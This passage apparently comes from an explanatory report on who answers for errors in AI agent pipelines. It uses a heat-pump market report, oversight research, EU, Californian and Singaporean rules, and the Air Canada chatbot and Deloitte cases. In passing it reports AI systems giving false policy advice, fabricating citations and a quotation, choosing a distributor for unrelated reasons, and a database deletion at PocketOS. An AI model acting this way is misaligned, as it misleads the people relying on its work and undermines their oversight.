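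The heat-pump run fails the tracking condition twice. The orchestrator chose a distributor for reasons unrelated to the manager's aims, and the forecast didn't respond to actual sales. A strength of the account is that it identifies these faults, which an approval click wouldn't have fixed. It is less clear whether the run meets the tracing condition, because the manager expects to answer for the report but may not know how handoffs work, and the engineer who does know works for the pipeline's maker and has never heard of the report. The conditions are also hard to measure, and it isn't obvious whose reasons should count when the manager and the directors want different things.

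*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when a company satisfies the tracing condition only on paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Designers, managers and automation share control of such systems, but investigators and the public tend to focus on the person nearest to the failure.

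The person nearest to a failure may still be responsible for it. A fair test is whether she had the information, time, competence and authority that oversight requires. A manager who had an afternoon, the sources and the right to reject the report has no good excuse for not opening the sources. A junior employee who had to approve 100 actions during her other work is in a crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, especially since Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands.

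Ben Green (2022) extends the criticism to the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the promise of human oversight helps to justify the use of flawed systems and shifts blame to the staff who operate them. Green would put the burden on the agency, which should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting it. The public should be able to review that case.

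Green was writing about governments, which often make decisions that people can't refuse, and a full public review would be excessive for a market report. Oversight can sometimes work, since better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half in one experiment described earlier. But his demand for evidence also applies to companies. A company that relies on a manager's review should be able to report how many planted errors she catches.

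### Five candidates for the heat-pump report

| Candidate | What it controlled | When it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the manager) | The brief, her review and what she told the board | If she had the means to check the deciding figures and presented unchecked ones as sound |
| The deploying company | The choice of pipeline, its settings, the manager's time and the decision to enter Poland | For the decision in any case, and for a review that it gave nobody time to do |
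| The pipeline's maker | The handoffs, the default checkpoints and the records | If the design hid the source's wording, or the maker sold the reports as verified |
| The model developer | Training, testing and the published description of the model | If it concealed or misdescribed a known weakness |
| The supplier of a hired specialist | The market researcher's instructions, tools and advertised skills | If the package lacked the skills it advertised |

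On these facts, the company bears the largest share of responsibility. It chose to spend millions based on a report that nobody had checked against its sources, and it would have profited if the venture had succeeded. The manager's share depends on how much time she had. The pipeline's maker bears more responsibility than its distance from the decision suggests, because it could foresee that condensing dozens of pages into one would lose the words "installed in homes", and it could have fixed this for every customer at once. The developer of a general-purpose model could foresee that the model would sometimes misread a page, but not what people would do based on the mistake.

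The specialist's supplier is the hardest party to classify. If the company downloads the package and runs it, the company can inspect, test and stop it. If the specialist runs on the supplier's own servers, the arrangement is what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where several organisations share agreed rules and none of them controls the whole. Their third category is the open environment, where agents deal with each other without a central authority. If a pipeline hires an unknown specialist there, the company may be unable to find anyone to hold responsible or sue.

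### What the law covers

Most of the new AI rules don't reach an ordinary business report.

| Rule | Date | Main effect | Does it cover the heat-pump report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software | No |
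| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously | Yes, if somebody sues there, but it creates no claim |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | 22 January 2026 | Recommends limits, checkpoints and clear human accountability | Yes, but it is voluntary |

Article 14 of the AI Act sets duties for providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Both articles were due to apply from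 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so Green's objection applies to them too. Six months of logs would also not be enough for the heat-pump company, which might need years to discover that Poland was a mistake.

The high-risk list includes uses in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, but not advice on entering a market. If the same pipeline later ranked applicants for jobs at the Polish branch, the company would probably be using a high-risk system and have to meet Article 26.

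The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover a company's lost profits, and it wouldn't cover the deletion of a business database like the one at PocketOS. If a pipeline wrote control software for a heat pump and a defect set a house on fire, the homeowner could claim against the heat-pump maker.

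Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, or argue that somebody else was at fault. In effect, the law rules out Matthias's gap as a defence, but it doesn't decide which of the five candidates should pay.

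The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that organisations deploying agents assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints and warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Of the four documents, it comes closest to describing what the heat-pump company should do, but the company is not legally required to follow it.

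That leaves ordinary contract and negligence law, which varies by country. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Two cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a British Columbia tribunal applied ordinary law to a chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply after buying his ticket. The chatbot also linked to another page on the site, where the policy ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund.

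Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about CA$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

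The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer with little reason to doubt the airline. It would help a Polish distributor that lost money relying on false sales figures from the heat-pump company more than it would help the company. The company ordered the report, knew a machine had written it and could have checked it.

The second case is closer to the heat-pump report because the product was a long document for a paying client. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had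 used a generative AI tool, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte had sold the report under its own name, so the client knew where to complain and nobody had to work out which agent or step had failed. That is a considerable practical advantage over a pipeline whose parts come from four companies. But the report was still published with false references, and a partial refund would do little for a client that had already acted on a wrong recommendation.

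### Fixing responsibility in advance

Companies can settle much of this before a run. Standard software terms typically disclaim the accuracy of the output and cap the seller's liability, often at the fees paid over a year. If the heat-pump company pays €10,000 a year for its pipeline and loses €1.2 million a year in Poland, such a cap would leave it with more than 99% of the first year's loss, even if the seller was clearly at fault.

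A small customer may not be able to raise the cap, and no sensible seller will guarantee a five-year forecast. Promises about the process are more realistic, and the customer can later check them against the record. The maker could promise to keep the original wording beside every figure, give notice before changing the model, preserve the trace for five years and accept responsibility for any specialist its software hires. The last promise is probably the most valuable, because the maker can vet suppliers and the manager can't.

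Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation, which are points where either a party accepts liability for everything further down the chain or the work stops until a person renews the authority. Since an agent has no money, the company behind it would have to accept the liability. A firebreak would make sense before an email goes to a distributor but would be excessive for each of the researcher's web searches.

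Professional sign-off assigns responsibility within the company. Engineers and auditors already sign work done largely by others, and their signatures matter because they can refuse to give them and may lose their licence for signing carelessly. A manager who signs an AI-written report usually has neither their independence nor their training. If the company gives her ten minutes to review it before a deadline, her signature mainly makes her take the blame for errors she had little chance to catch.

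A useful sign-off is therefore specific. The manager might write that she checked the market size, the price and the profit margin against their original sources, that a Polish lawyer checked the subsidy rules, and that nobody checked the profiles of the distributors. The company would have to give her the two hours this takes and let her refuse to sign without penalty. The directors would then know which parts of the report they were taking on trust, and they would be responsible for the choice if they went ahead anyway.
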